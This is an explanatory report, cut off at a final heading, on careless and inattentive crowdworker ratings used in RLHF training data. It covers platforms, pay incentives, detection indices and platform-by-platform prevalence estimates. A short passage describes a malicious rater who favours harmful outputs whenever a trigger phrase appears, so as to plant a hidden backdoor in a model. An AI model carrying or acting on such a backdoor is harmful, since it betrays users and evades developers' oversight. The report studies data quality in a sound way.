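# Careless and inattentive crowdworker responses as corrupted training data: how common they are and why they are not random noise

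## Paid human answers as training data, and what makes an answer careless

Careless responding means answering a question without giving it enough attention for its content to determine the answer. Psychologists know it from questionnaires, where some people click down a column of identical answers, or pick at random, to reach the end. Developers of artificial intelligence face the same problem because they buy human judgments in bulk and train models on them. Many of those judgments come from crowdworkers, people who find work through a website and earn a fixed sum for each survey they answer or chatbot reply they rate. In the training data, a rating given without reading looks the same as a considered one. The harm from careless ratings depends on how many there are and whether their errors cancel out. Engineers have mostly assumed that the errors do cancel out, but that assumption is doubtful.

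### The platforms and how they pay

The best-known crowdwork platform was Amazon Mechanical Turk, or MTurk, launched in 2005. Businesses and researchers posted small tasks there, and workers chose among them. Kauffman (2026), who relied on MTurk as a full-time job, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that it once had more than 500,000 workers signed up. The tasks included surveys, content moderation and AI training, and the work was typically underpaid. Amazon closed the platform on September 30, 2026, but much of researchers' evidence on careless answering comes from its workers.

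Prolific, a British company, and Connect, run by the American firm CloudResearch, recruit people mainly for research studies, and Prolific also supplies raters to AI developers. Survey marketplaces such as Cint are brokers that route respondents from many separate opt-in panels (pools of people who volunteered to take online surveys for pay) to customers' surveys. A researcher who uses one may know little about where a given respondent came from.

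These platforms all pay by the task. A worker paid 20 cents to compare two chatbot replies would earn $6 an hour at two minutes per comparison and $36 an hour at twenty seconds. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out that evaluators paid by the example have an incentive to cut corners. Customers can usually refuse to pay for work they judge to be bad, but this discourages carelessness only where they can detect it, so workers who answer without reading gain most when their answers look ordinary.

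### From a rating to a trained model

Developers turn to human ratings where they cannot write down what they want. A program can check whether a sum is right, but nobody has a formula for the kinder reply or the clearer explanation. Preference data, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, is a stand-in for the precise objective that developers are unable to specify. The usual way of using it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works like this:

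1. A rater sees a prompt and two outputs from a language model and picks the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give every output a score. Training adjusts the scores until the differences between them predict the raters' choices, usually by way of a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model.
3. The language model then produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A penalty commonly keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it began.

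In the third step, the reward model scores text that no human has looked at, so it keeps applying whatever it learned from bad labels. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats these methods as close relatives of RLHF, and this report does too, because they depend on the same labels.

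*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made this recipe popular. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips from simulated robots and Atari games and said which clip showed the better behaviour. They took three to five seconds per comparison on average. Such quick answers aren't evidence of carelessness, because the clips were so short. Chatbot raters often compare two replies of several paragraphs each, which take longer to read.

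Human raters no longer do all of this work. In mathematics and programming, developers can reward a model for answers that a computer has checked. Elsewhere, a language model can act as the rater for much less money. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put the cost of a human preference label at about $1.30, counting labour only, and that of a synthetic example at one to two cents, including generating the conversation. They then trained three open models on the data each budget could buy. Synthetic data matched or beat every human source at every budget where they tried both. On helpfulness, the best human data overtook it for two of the three models, but only at $13,000, whereas synthetic data had produced most of its gains within a few hundred dollars. On summarization, human data never caught up.

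The developers' own documents suggest that careless raters are still a problem, because companies continue to use human judgments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September, says that the company engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Google (2026), in a July summary of the training data for its Gemini models, lists human-preference data among the material used after the initial training. In lecture slides from 2026, Lambert reports that synthetic text has largely replaced human writing for instruction data, the worked examples that show a model how to reply. The slides describe a mixed picture for preference data, because academic work finds synthetic data comparable while the leading companies guard their human data as a competitive advantage. Lambert adds that evaluation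 still needs people as a reference point.

When developers replace human raters with a language model, they check it against human labels, so even a small number of those labels now matters a great deal. In Banerjee and colleagues' check, two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons per task, and the AI judge agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other. If the two had labelled the comparisons without reading them, the check would have been worthless, and the problem would have been hard to detect from the numbers alone.

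### What counts as careless

Survey researchers have several names for careless answering. Ward and Meade (2023), in *Dealing with Careless Responding in Survey Data*, say that it occurs when respondents "fail to read item content or give sufficient attention". Bowling, Huang and DeSimone (2025), in *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments*, prefer "insufficient effort responding" and include people who ignore the instructions or give no thought to their replies. "Inattentive responding" means much the same thing. Some careless respondents give the same answer all the way down the page, which researchers call straightlining. Others choose at random, or skim while doing something else. Many are careless for only part of a survey, so it is safer to apply the label to answers than to people.

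A practical test for carelessness is whether the answer depends on the question. If the two replies on the screen swapped places, an attentive rater would still choose the better one, while a careless rater who had clicked on the left would click there again.

Ratings can also be wrong, or seem wrong, for reasons other than carelessness. For example, a rater may have to choose between two replies to a parent whose child has a fever, one of which recommends an unsafe dose of medicine. A rater who reads both replies but misses the unsafe dose has made an honest mistake. Effort does not prevent all such mistakes. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, although they had unlimited time.

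A rater may also falsely claim to be a nurse to qualify for a task. That person lacks the background the task requires, but may still answer with great care.

Two competent, attentive raters can also disagree. "Helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues observe in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for preserving such differences in preference data. Discarding every minority answer as careless would remove these differences.

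Having no opinion is harder to separate from carelessness. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave essentially random answers. They had no settled view but answered anyway. A rater who finds two chatbot greetings equally good is in the same position, because the form requires a choice. If the developer repeats the question a week later, this rater and a careless one may both contradict themselves, so a consistency test will not tell them apart. Supervision might get a judgment from the careless rater, who could have given one, but it will not help when the rater has no preference to report.

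Deliberate poisoning is the opposite of careless answering. Casper and colleagues describe a malicious rater who favours harmful behaviour whenever a certain trigger phrase appears, to plant a hidden flaw in the model. This takes close reading, and the attacker chooses where the errors go, so Casper and colleagues are right to list it separately from inattention.

Widely available chatbots have given workers another way to avoid the task. An AI-assisted response is one that a human submits after a chatbot supplied all or part of it. An AI agent respondent is software that completes the whole survey or rating task with no human answering. Neither is strictly careless, because the chatbot's output depends on the question, perhaps more closely than a tired person's answer would. But both lack the human judgment that the developer paid for, and if many workers consult the same few chatbots, their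 answers will share any leanings those chatbots have. Casper and colleagues warned in 2023 that such outsourcing defeats the purpose of human oversight.

### Random and systematic error

One way a bathroom scale can be wrong is through random error, reading a little high one moment and a little low the next. The errors are as likely to be high as low, and the error in one reading doesn't help predict the error in the next. If a single reading is typically off by one kilo, the average of a hundred readings is typically off by only a tenth of a kilo, because the error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings.

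Now suppose the scale is steady but reads two kilos heavy. The average will be two kilos too high no matter how many readings are taken. This is called systematic error. The term also covers errors that depend on who or what is on the scale. If a scale reads two kilos heavy for men and two kilos light for women, the average for a town with equal numbers of each will be correct, but every comparison between men and women will be wrong.

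Machine learning researchers commonly assume that careless ratings behave like random noise. Christiano and colleagues built this assumption into their reward model by giving every comparison a 10% chance that the human "responds uniformly at random". If the scores imply that a rater should prefer clip A with probability *p*, the predicted probability that the rater chooses A is 0.9*p* + 0.05. This never rises above 95%, however much better A is, so one absurd choice does not force a large change in the scores. This is a sensible precaution, but the 10% is the same for every rater and every pair of clips, and the imagined careless rater is as likely to pick one clip as the other. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark that uses simulated raters, also produces mistakes by flipping a preference with a set probability, although it includes a short-sighted rater that gives more weight to the end of a clip.

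The idea is still current. A chapter summary from Manning, the publisher of Lambert's textbook, gives the rule of thumb that human preference labels contain a lot of random error but little systematic error, and that the reverse is true of synthetic ones. If that holds for careless answers, the remedy is to collect more labels, so that the attentive majority outweighs the rest.

In their survey of the limits of RLHF, Casper and colleagues list "simple mistakes due to limited time, attention, or care" among the method's problems. They class the problem as tractable, meaning that better practice within RLHF can reduce it but not eliminate it. They also note that mistakes can be correlated across annotators. For example, raters who have to pick text that satisfies certain constraints may all come to favor evasive answers. When mistakes are correlated in this way, adding raters helps much less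 than the square-root rule predicts, because the rule assumes that errors are independent.

### Why most of the evidence comes from surveys

Companies seldom publish the human ratings they train on, or much about them, so outsiders can rarely check those ratings for careless answers. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the major RLHF papers found that most of their methodology sections gave no statistics on how far annotators agreed with one another. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of a project that grades AI developers on openness, marks Google "not disclosed" on its methods of acquiring data, a heading that includes human annotation. Most of what is known about how often people answer carelessly comes from survey researchers, who have long included questions with known answers in their questionnaires and reported how many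 people failed them.

Much of the research on careless survey answers should carry over to rating tasks, because both can draw on the same platforms, and sometimes the same people, under the same kind of pay. Workers can also avoid effort in similar ways, such as clicking the same position every time or answering before they have had time to read.

Rating chatbot replies differs from answering surveys in ways that could make carelessness more or less likely. Bowling and colleagues describe a rule that flags a survey page when the respondent spends less than two seconds per question, which makes sense for one-line statements. An ordinary adult takes about two and a half minutes to read two chatbot replies of 300 words each, so a rater who skips them saves far more time and is presumably more tempted to do so. Rating also goes on for longer. The contractors in the 2017 experiments compared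 several hundred to several thousand pairs for each task, which can cause boredom but also gives the employer a long record to inspect. Some employers screen raters strictly from the start. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI chose evaluators partly for their agreement with its own researchers. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two concrete replies is sometimes a more direct task than answering a question about abstract preferences, at least when one reply is plainly better.

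The mechanisms of carelessness therefore generalize across settings better than the percentages do. If a tenth of the people in an online survey fail an attention check, the share of careless preference labels at an AI company could still be well below or well above a tenth, and outsiders have little way of finding out which.

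## How careless answers are detected, and why the tests disagree

Some careless people pass attention checks and some careful people fail them, so the share of people who fail a check is not the share who were careless. A test's sensitivity is the share of careless respondents it flags, and its specificity is the share of careful respondents it does not flag. A test with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95 would catch seven in ten careless people and wrongly flag one careful person in twenty.

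Researchers can't calculate either number from an ordinary survey, because they don't know which respondents were careless. Instead, they have looked at how a test is built to work out what it should catch. They have also asked some participants in experiments to answer carelessly, then checked whom the tests flagged.

### Questions with known answers

The most direct method is to insert a question whose right answer the researcher already knows. Instructed items tell the respondent what to choose, such as "please select four for this item" (Kung, 2018). Infrequency items, also called bogus items, are statements that almost nobody could truthfully endorse, such as "I have never used a computer". Some researchers exclude anyone who fails a single item, while others allow one or two failures.

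Some careless people pass these checks by luck. Someone who clicks at random on a five-point scale picks the instructed answer one time in five. Infrequency items are easier to pass by accident because any degree of disagreement counts as a pass. On a six-point scale, half the options pass, so one random clicker in eight would pass three such items, and one in 256 would pass eight. Adding more items does not help catch someone who clicks "disagree" all the way down the page, because that person passes every one.

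Careful people sometimes fail infrequency items. Someone paid every two weeks might agree with the well-known item "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns" because half of it is true. In *Careless responding detection revisited*, Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024) chose "I have never brushed my teeth" and two similar statements for their first experiments because people in an earlier study could find no good reason to agree with them.

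Experienced crowdworkers also know what instructed items look like. In *Using Markov Chains to Detect Careless Responding in Survey Research*, Biemann, Koch-Bayram and colleagues gave 465 Mechanical Turk workers a long and deliberately tedious questionnaire. Several workers repeated one answer or a simple pattern throughout, including on the infrequency items, and broke off only for the three instructed items. Their answers to the instructed items mostly showed that they were watching for such items.

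### Speed, runs and patterns

Indirect tests need no special questions, because researchers compute them from the answers or the timing after the survey. The simplest uses response time. The usual cutoff is two seconds per item, which later researchers trace to *Detecting and Deterring Insufficient Effort Responding to Surveys* (Huang, Curran and colleagues, 2012). *The Quick and the Careless* (Bowling, Huang and colleagues, 2021) counts the pages on which a respondent was faster than this cutoff.

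A response-time cutoff misses careless people who answer slowly, for instance because they are watching television. Biemann and colleagues found that the two-second rule flagged 80% of the 1,672 people who gave the same answer to all 50 items of a personality questionnaire, even though some items were worded in opposite directions. In a second dataset, on career interests, the rule flagged only 46% of the 388 people who gave the same answer to every item. Some of those 388 may have been sincere, because that questionnaire had no reversed items and a person could dislike every job task on the list.

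Another test, longstring, finds the longest run of identical answers. The sequence 1-1-1-1-1-2-2 has a longest run of five. Cutoffs vary with the questionnaire. Schroeders, Schmidt and Gnambs (2021), in *Detecting Careless Responding in Survey Data Using Stochastic Gradient Boosting*, treated six in a row as suspicious. This test catches straightlining but misses a person who alternates between 4 and 5. Some researchers instead calculate the standard deviation of each person's answers and flag low values, but this misses anyone who swings between 1 and 5.

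Biemann and colleagues designed an index called Laz.R to catch all such patterns. It measures how well a person's last answer predicts the next one, using a Markov chain, which is a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Count how often each answer *i* is directly followed by each answer *j*. Call this count *n*(*i*,*j*).
2. Divide each count by the number of times anything followed *i*. This gives the probability *p*(*i*,*j*) that the person moves from *i* to *j*.
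3. Multiply each probability by its count, add up the products, and divide by the number of transitions, which is one less than the number of items *N*.

Laz.R = Σ *p*(*i*,*j*) × *n*(*i*,*j*) / (*N* − 1)

The result is the average probability of the steps the person actually took. Suppose someone answers 50 items on a four-point scale by repeating 1-2-3-4-3-2. A 1 always leads to a 2, which happens nine times, and a 4 always leads to a 3, which happens eight times. From 2 and from 3, the person goes up half the time and down half the time, with eight steps of each kind. The sum is 9 + 8 + (4 × 0.5 × 8) = 33, and dividing by 49 transitions gives 0.67. Pure straightlining scores 1, as does alternating between two answers throughout. Fifty random answers on a five-point scale score about 0.27.

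The index is unreliable for short questionnaires, because ten random answers can score 0.56 or even 0.72 by chance, so Biemann and colleagues advise using at least twenty items. They set a separate cutoff for each dataset by sorting everyone's scores from highest to lowest and using an algorithm to find where the curve levels off. This put 6.4% of the personality respondents above the cutoff, 14.9% of the career-interest respondents and 18.3% of the workers given the tedious questionnaire.

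### Consistency and outliers

People who agree that they enjoy parties usually also agree that they like meeting strangers. Consistency tests identify respondents whose answers break such links. The researcher finds pairs of items that correlate strongly across the whole sample, commonly above 0.60, then checks whether each person's answers within those pairs rise and fall together. Answers to items of opposite meaning should move in opposite directions. A related test splits each scale into two halves and correlates a person's scores on them. Goldammer and colleagues repeat this over many random splits, which proved more accurate than using a single split.

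These tests work only if the questionnaire contains overlapping items, which is partly why *Learning to Pay Attention* (2026) recommends writing them. The tests also fail on straightliners, because a correlation is undefined for someone whose answers never vary.

Outlier tests compare each person with the rest of the sample. The standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

*D*² = (*x* − *m*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*x* − *m*),

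where *x* is the list of a person's answers, *m* is the list of average answers, and *S* is the matrix that records how the items vary together. A person who departs from the average in a way that most people's answers rule out gets a larger distance than one who departs just as far in a common direction. Schroeders and colleagues flagged distances beyond the 95% level. The measure catches random clicking well, but it also flags honest people with unusual personalities and misses careless people who stay near the average. It assumes, too, that most of the sample was careful. If careless answers dominate, careful people become the outliers.

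Biemann and colleagues calculated where artificial answer patterns would rank among 874,434 real personality questionnaires. In the table, a rank of 1 puts a pattern among the most suspicious 1%, and a rank of 100 puts it among the least suspicious.

| Pattern of answers | Longest run | Consistency of similar items | Mahalanobis distance | Laz.R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-1-1-1-1… | 1 | no value | 2 | 1 |
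| 4-4-4-4-4… | 1 | no value | 11 | 1 |
| 4-5-4-5-4… | 100 | 44 | 17 | 1 |
| 1-2-3-4-5-4-3… | 100 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Random, all answers equally likely (average) | 60 | 3 | 2 | 84 |

A researcher who flagged the most suspicious 5% of respondents on any one test would miss at least one of these patterns. Laz.R detects all of them except random clicking, which gets a more careful-looking score than most real people's answers do.

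Few of the indirect tests work unchanged on people who compare chatbot replies. If the developer shuffles which reply appears on the left, a careful rater who judges a hundred pairs will probably choose the same side six times in a row at some point by chance. A cutoff of six would flag most raters. Consistency tests need overlapping questions, so the developer has to pay raters to judge some pairs twice.

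### Experiments with instructed carelessness

Goldammer and colleagues ran the most thorough experiments so far. In the first, 357 Swiss conscripts watched a five-minute video of a man presenting himself as a candidate for non-commissioned officer, then rated his personality on 60 items. The researchers told some conscripts to answer accurately and others to finish the survey as quickly as possible without being caught, either throughout or for the last third. A second experiment, with 341 conscripts, used items all worded in the same direction. Two more experiments each used 481 workers from Prolific, who described their own personalities carefully and then did it again, some of them carelessly.

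The table shows the share of careless respondents each test caught when the researchers set it to flag 5% of careful answers. The combined column uses every indirect index that performed better than chance on its own.

| Participants and direct test | Careless part | Caught by direct test | Caught by combined indirect indices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscripts, 3 infrequency items | last third | 35% | 69% |
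| | all | 47% | 73% |
| Conscripts, 3 infrequency items, one-directional wording | last third | 12% | 51% |
| | all | 47% | 72% |
| Prolific, 8 infrequency items | last third | 58% | 100% |
| | all | 95% | 100% |
| Prolific, 8 instructed items | last third | 54% | 61% |
| | all | 69% | 100% |

The indirect indices performed better in every row, but only four of the eight differences were statistically significant after Goldammer and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The indices' advantage over infrequency items was clearest when only three items were used. Eight infrequency items did better than most of the single indices, and the researchers now recommend using at least eight.

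The perfect scores may overstate how well the combined formula works. Goldammer and colleagues do not report testing it on new respondents, and a formula that merges a dozen indices will fit the 120 or so people it was built on better than it fits anyone else. They also calculated the outlier measures using careful respondents as the norm, which a researcher with an ordinary survey cannot do.

Schroeders and colleagues got much worse results from a stricter trial. They recruited 605 people in Germany for a 60-item personality questionnaire and told 244 of them to finish quickly without reading carefully. They evaluated the tests on samples with 10% careless respondents, about the rate that many surveys report. Six established indices had sensitivities between 0.11 and 0.38 and specificities between 0.70 and 0.94. A machine-learning model that used both answers and response times reached a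 sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.71 on participants it had not been trained on. Because careful people outnumbered careless ones nine to one, 81% of the people it flagged were careful.

The same tests performed far better on simulated data. Mahalanobis distance detected every simulated random clicker but only 18% of the real people whom Schroeders and colleagues had told to be careless. *Detecting careless respondents in web-based questionnaires* (2016) also reports lower sensitivity for real respondents than for simulated ones. People in a hurry seldom answer at random. They may read half of an item or answer the easy ones properly, so their answers look much like everyone else's.

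All these experiments require participants to pay attention to an instruction not to pay attention. Biemann and colleagues told 219 of their 465 Mechanical Turk workers to respond without effort and promised no penalty, but those workers answered much like the others. When asked later whether they had received such an instruction, the two groups gave nearly the same average reply, 3.30 and 3.21 on a five-point scale. The experiment may have failed because many workers in both groups had not read their instructions, which is the kind of inattention it was meant to study.

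### Different kinds of carelessness

Denison and Wiernik (2022), in *Careless Response Processes are Heterogeneous*, object that an experiment can test an index only against the kind of carelessness the experiment produces. They were criticizing a study by Goldammer et al. (2020), which had concluded that the longest run of identical answers was useless for detection. Some participants in that study were told to give the opposite of their true answer, which is not careless because it requires reading the question. Others were told, on alternate pages, to choose any option whether or not it applied to them, which encourages scattered answers. Neither group had much reason to straightline, so the study was a poor test of an index meant to detect straightlining.

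Denison and Wiernik argue that real careless respondents may be too consistent or too inconsistent, and that no single index can detect both. They recommend giving participants a goal, such as finishing quickly while appearing careful, and letting them decide how to reach it.

Goldammer and colleagues' 2024 instructions to the conscripts were close to this suggestion, yet the longest run was still among the weakest indices, and it did no better than chance when all the items were worded in the same direction. This weakens the case for using longest runs as a test on their own. But the conscripts were trying not to be caught, and Goldammer and colleagues acknowledge that straightlining is easy to spot. Workers who expect no inspection have less reason to avoid it. Denison and Wiernik cite a survey in which 3.5% of participants picked the same option repeatedly. Their broader point looks right,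 because it follows from how the indices work and the ranks of the artificial patterns support it.

It also explains why the tests disagree about real people. Across the 874,434 personality questionnaires, the correlation between Laz.R and Mahalanobis distance was 0.02, so one score barely predicts the other. The review *Methods for the detection of carelessly invalid responses in survey data* notes that failing one test can make a person less likely to fail another. A straightliner, for example, may look perfectly consistent. Two tests can therefore flag very different shares of the same respondents, such as 7% and 22% in one sample discussed later.

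The review recommends applying several tests in series, each aimed at a different kind of carelessness. This raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. If five tests each wrongly flag 5% of careful people, and their mistakes are independent, about 23% of careful people will be flagged at least once. Stricter cutoffs reduce these false flags, but each test then catches fewer careless people.

### From flag rate to prevalence

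A flag rate combines correct flags on careless people with false flags on careful ones:

flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Here prevalence means the true share of careless respondents. Solving for it gives

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If the test with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 22% of a sample, the estimated prevalence is 0.17 / 0.65, or about 26%. This is higher than the flag rate because the test misses three in ten careless people. If it flags 6%, the estimate is 0.01 / 0.65, or about 1.5%. In a sample of 1,000, the test would then correctly flag about 11 of 15 careless people and wrongly flag about 49 of 985 careful ones, so about four in five flags would be false.

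Low flag rates are hard to interpret because the estimated share of careless people depends heavily on the assumed specificity. At a flag rate of 6%, the estimate is nearly 6% if the true specificity is 0.98, but zero if it is 0.94. At a flag rate of 22%, the same change lowers the estimate only from 29% to 25%. The experiments measure specificity far too imprecisely to settle the low cases, and a figure from Swiss conscripts may not hold for crowdworkers. A reported flag rate of 5% or 6% is therefore compatible with almost no carelessness, but also with a share of careless people higher than the flag rate if the test has few false alarms and low sensitivity.

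### Why language models have weakened the tests

Most of these tests look for answers that don't depend on the question, or that come too fast for anyone to have read it. They were useful because ignoring the questions used to be the easiest way to finish a survey. A chatbot's answers do depend on the questions, so a worker who uses one can skip the reading without leaving the traces these tests look for. Biemann and colleagues warn that some paid respondents may use bots while deliberately trying to pass the checks to protect their pay.

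Passing a check was never strong evidence that a person had read the questions, and it is weaker evidence now that workers can answer with chatbots. The prevalence formula does not correct for this, because researchers measured its sensitivity on people answering in a hurry. If a platform's flag rate falls from one year to the next, its workers may have become more careful, or the careless ones may have switched to chatbots. Distinguishing between these explanations requires separate tests for AI use.

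## How common careless human answers are on each platform

Published estimates of careless answering run from about 3% of respondents to more than 90%. In *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* (2025), Esch, Mylonopoulos and Theoharakis gave the same questionnaire to people on four platforms in February 2024. An infrequency scale flagged 2.8% of respondents on Prolific and 94.9% on Mechanical Turk.

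Most estimates fall between those two. *Careless responding in crowdsourced alcohol research* (Jones, Earnest and colleagues, 2021) pooled 48 studies that had recruited drinkers and other adults online and reported how many participants they flagged as careless. *The quality of data collected online* (Brühlmann, Petralito and colleagues, 2020) ran many tests on a single sample from FigureEight, a crowdwork platform formerly called CrowdFlower.

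Several studies have compared platforms directly. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) tested four commercial sources and a pool of psychology students. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* (Stagnaro and colleagues, 2026) covered more sources and more people. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) compared online participants with two benchmarks, people in a laboratory and AI agents.

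| Study | People and date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | 48 online alcohol studies, from a search covering 2011–2021 | Whatever each study used | 11.7% flagged on average |
| Brühlmann and colleagues | 394 US workers on FigureEight, published 2020 | Statistical grouping on eight indicators | 45.9% in the careless group; 6% to 27% flagged by single tests |
| Douglas and colleagues | 2,729 US adults, published 2023 | Falling short on any of seven criteria | Prolific 32%, CloudResearch 38%, Qualtrics 47%, students 47%, MTurk 74% |
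| Stagnaro and colleagues | 13,053 people in nine opt-in samples, published 2026 | Attention, effort, honesty, speed and dropout | Substantial differences between samples |
| Esch and colleagues | 1,635 US residents, February 2024 | More than 11.5 points on an 11-item infrequency scale | Prolific 2.8%, Qualtrics 9.1%, Pollfish 14.0%, MTurk 94.9% |
| Celebi and colleagues | Online participants, laboratory subjects and AI agents, published 2026 | Separate checks for attention, AI use and duplicate accounts | High quality on some platforms but not others |

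The percentages are all flag rates, and for most of these tests nobody knows the sensitivity or specificity well enough to apply the correction formula.

### How the test changes the figure

The studies behind the 11.7% average differ widely. Among those that Jones and colleagues list, Phung et al. excluded none of 100 MTurk workers, who had to get two of three validation questions right. Rodriguez et al. flagged 83% of 4,335 people from Qualtrics panels, using two instructed questions and a speed check. Almost all of the variation between studies (*I*² = 99.7%) was due to something other than sampling error.

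The average also depends on how the data are analyzed. It fell to 8.9% when Jones and colleagues removed three outlying studies, and rose to 18.6% when they adjusted for studies that appeared to be missing from the literature. About one in ten is a fair summary of the share of participants that researchers in this field exclude. It is a less reliable estimate of how many were careless, because the figure was higher in studies with more check items, and nearly half of the 96 eligible studies reported no check.

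The wording of the check questions can change how many people are flagged as careless, even when the platform and the number of checks stay the same. Robinson et al. twice surveyed British participants on Prolific, using two absurd questions each time. They flagged 13% in the study published in 2020, which asked whether people had ever been to Mars, but only 1.7% in the one published in 2021, which asked what planet people lived on. Prolific's users are unlikely to have become that much more careful between the two surveys, and some people probably answered the Mars question as a joke.

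The share of workers counted as careless also depends on how many failed checks researchers tolerate. Brühlmann and colleagues put one infrequency item and one instructed item in their survey. Of the 394 workers, 13% failed both and 35% failed at least one. When they counted everyone flagged by any of their methods, the share rose to 59%.

Their headline figure of 45.9% needs similar care, because it is closer to the share of people who slipped at least once than to the share who ignored the survey. They used latent profile analysis, which groups people with similar scores across many measures, and found three groups. Everyone in the two better groups had passed both attention checks and written an adequate answer to an open question, so failing any one of those three put a person in the careless group. The open question asked for at least 50 words in complete sentences about a bad experience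 with an online shop, and some people who wrote too little may have read everything else. The careless group still did poorly overall, with fewer than half of its members passing the instructed item.

Douglas and colleagues set an even stricter standard. To count as high-quality, respondents had to fail no more than one of five attention checks, take at least three minutes, and say at the end that their data were good. They also could not write a meaningless comment in the optional text box or share a worker ID, IP address or geographical location with another respondent. The study did not apply the address and location criteria to the students, who were all on one campus. Most people passed each attention check. Even on MTurk, 94% selected "strongly agree" when told to and 98% could multiply three by four. But 26% of MTurk respondents counted as high-quality, mainly because 47% shared a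 location with someone else and 46% did not vouch for their own data. Shared locations are a sign of fraud more than of inattention, so the 74% who fell short shouldn't be read as a rate of careless answering.

Celebi and colleagues avoid this mixture by scoring the problems separately. Their companion website, Survey Data Quality Lab's *Data Quality Hub*, lists two measures of attention: choosing the leftmost or rightmost option when told to, and typing four numbers shown one after another in a short video. Other measures on the site look for pasted text, AI-written answers and several submissions from the same device. A developer buying ratings would also need to separate these problems, because better instructions might help an inattentive rater but wouldn't stop one person from running ten accounts.

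### Platforms and their filters

Esch and colleagues used the same scale and cutoff on every platform, so different tests cannot explain the gap between 2.8% and 94.9%. The scale runs from 0 to 44, and people who ignored the questions and clicked evenly across the options would average 22. The MTurk sample averaged 20.8 and the Prolific sample 2.1.

Other answers from the same MTurk workers are evidence that the scale was not simply too harsh. Esch and colleagues also included a short questionnaire on how much people enjoy thinking. Cronbach's alpha measures how strongly answers to a questionnaire's items correlate, and it is usually above 0.7 for an established scale. On Prolific it was 0.89. On MTurk it was 0.07, which means that a worker's answer to one item barely predicted their answers to the others. Among the 22 MTurk workers who passed the infrequency scale, alpha was a normal 0.84.

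Ordinary attention checks missed most of the careless answering. About 77% of the whole MTurk sample passed at least two of three checks but failed the infrequency scale. The MTurk workers also did fairly well on trick reasoning problems, better than the Qualtrics and Pollfish respondents. They may have put more effort into questions they recognized as having right answers, or found the answers elsewhere.

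Filtering explains much of the difference between platforms. Douglas and colleagues recruited one sample directly from MTurk and another, at the same pay, through CloudResearch, which blocked suspicious locations and admitted only MTurk workers it had approved. High-quality respondents made up 62% of the CloudResearch sample and 26% of the direct sample. Some of that improvement is automatic, because the standard for high quality included location.

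A memory question in the same survey gives a cleaner comparison. Participants watched one of three 75-second videos about sustainability and later picked its description from three options. 52% answered correctly in the direct MTurk sample and 82% in the filtered sample. If everyone who didn't know the answer guessed evenly among the three, about 28% of the direct MTurk sample knew it, compared with about 73% of the filtered sample. The same estimate for Prolific, the best platform, is about 75%, so about a quarter of its participants had either not followed the short video or forgotten it.

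Douglas and colleagues got the poor MTurk result even though they required workers to have a 95% approval rate and at least 100 completed surveys. Such pre-screening is common, but Jones and colleagues found no significant difference between MTurk studies that reported it and those that did not.

Some companies remove bad responses before the customer sees them, which lowers the apparent rate of careless answers. Esch and colleagues saw this effect in an earlier round, in January 2021, when they bought two samples from Pollfish, a survey company that recruits through mobile apps. Pollfish applied its automated filter to only one of the samples. Hardly anyone in the filtered sample failed two or more of the three attention checks, but between a fifth and a quarter of the unfiltered sample did. Pollfish did not show the researchers whom it had removed, so they couldn't check whether the filter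 had also removed some particular kind of careful respondent.

People recruited to form a cross-section of the population seem to be somewhat less attentive. Stagnaro and colleagues found that samples with demographic quotas were more representative but often produced less valid responses. Developers who want raters to resemble the public face the same trade-off. According to an online summary of the study, Prolific and CloudResearch's Connect were in the top tier for validity, while MTurk without filters and Lucid, a marketplace that uses quotas, were at the bottom. The summary suggests phone use as a reason, because about 70% of Lucid respondents used phones, compared with fewer than 10% on most other sources. Esch and colleagues' results count against that explanation. Within Prolific and within Qualtrics, phone users scored about the same on the infrequency scale as computer users. Phone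 users on Pollfish did somewhat worse, but device had almost no effect once the researchers controlled for platform and other differences. People who answer on phones may just come from sources that recruit less committed participants.

Much of the research comparing platforms comes from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Douglas and colleagues recount that people affiliated with Prolific, including its chief executive, published a comparison in which Prolific came out ahead. CloudResearch's team then pointed out that the researchers had switched off many of CloudResearch's filters, and the Prolific group added a second study with the filters on. OConnel et al. (2025) note that CloudResearch sponsored the reply, which favoured CloudResearch. Douglas and colleagues took no money from any platform, which makes their finding that Prolific and filtered MTurk workers performed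 similarly more trustworthy.

### Pay, length and year

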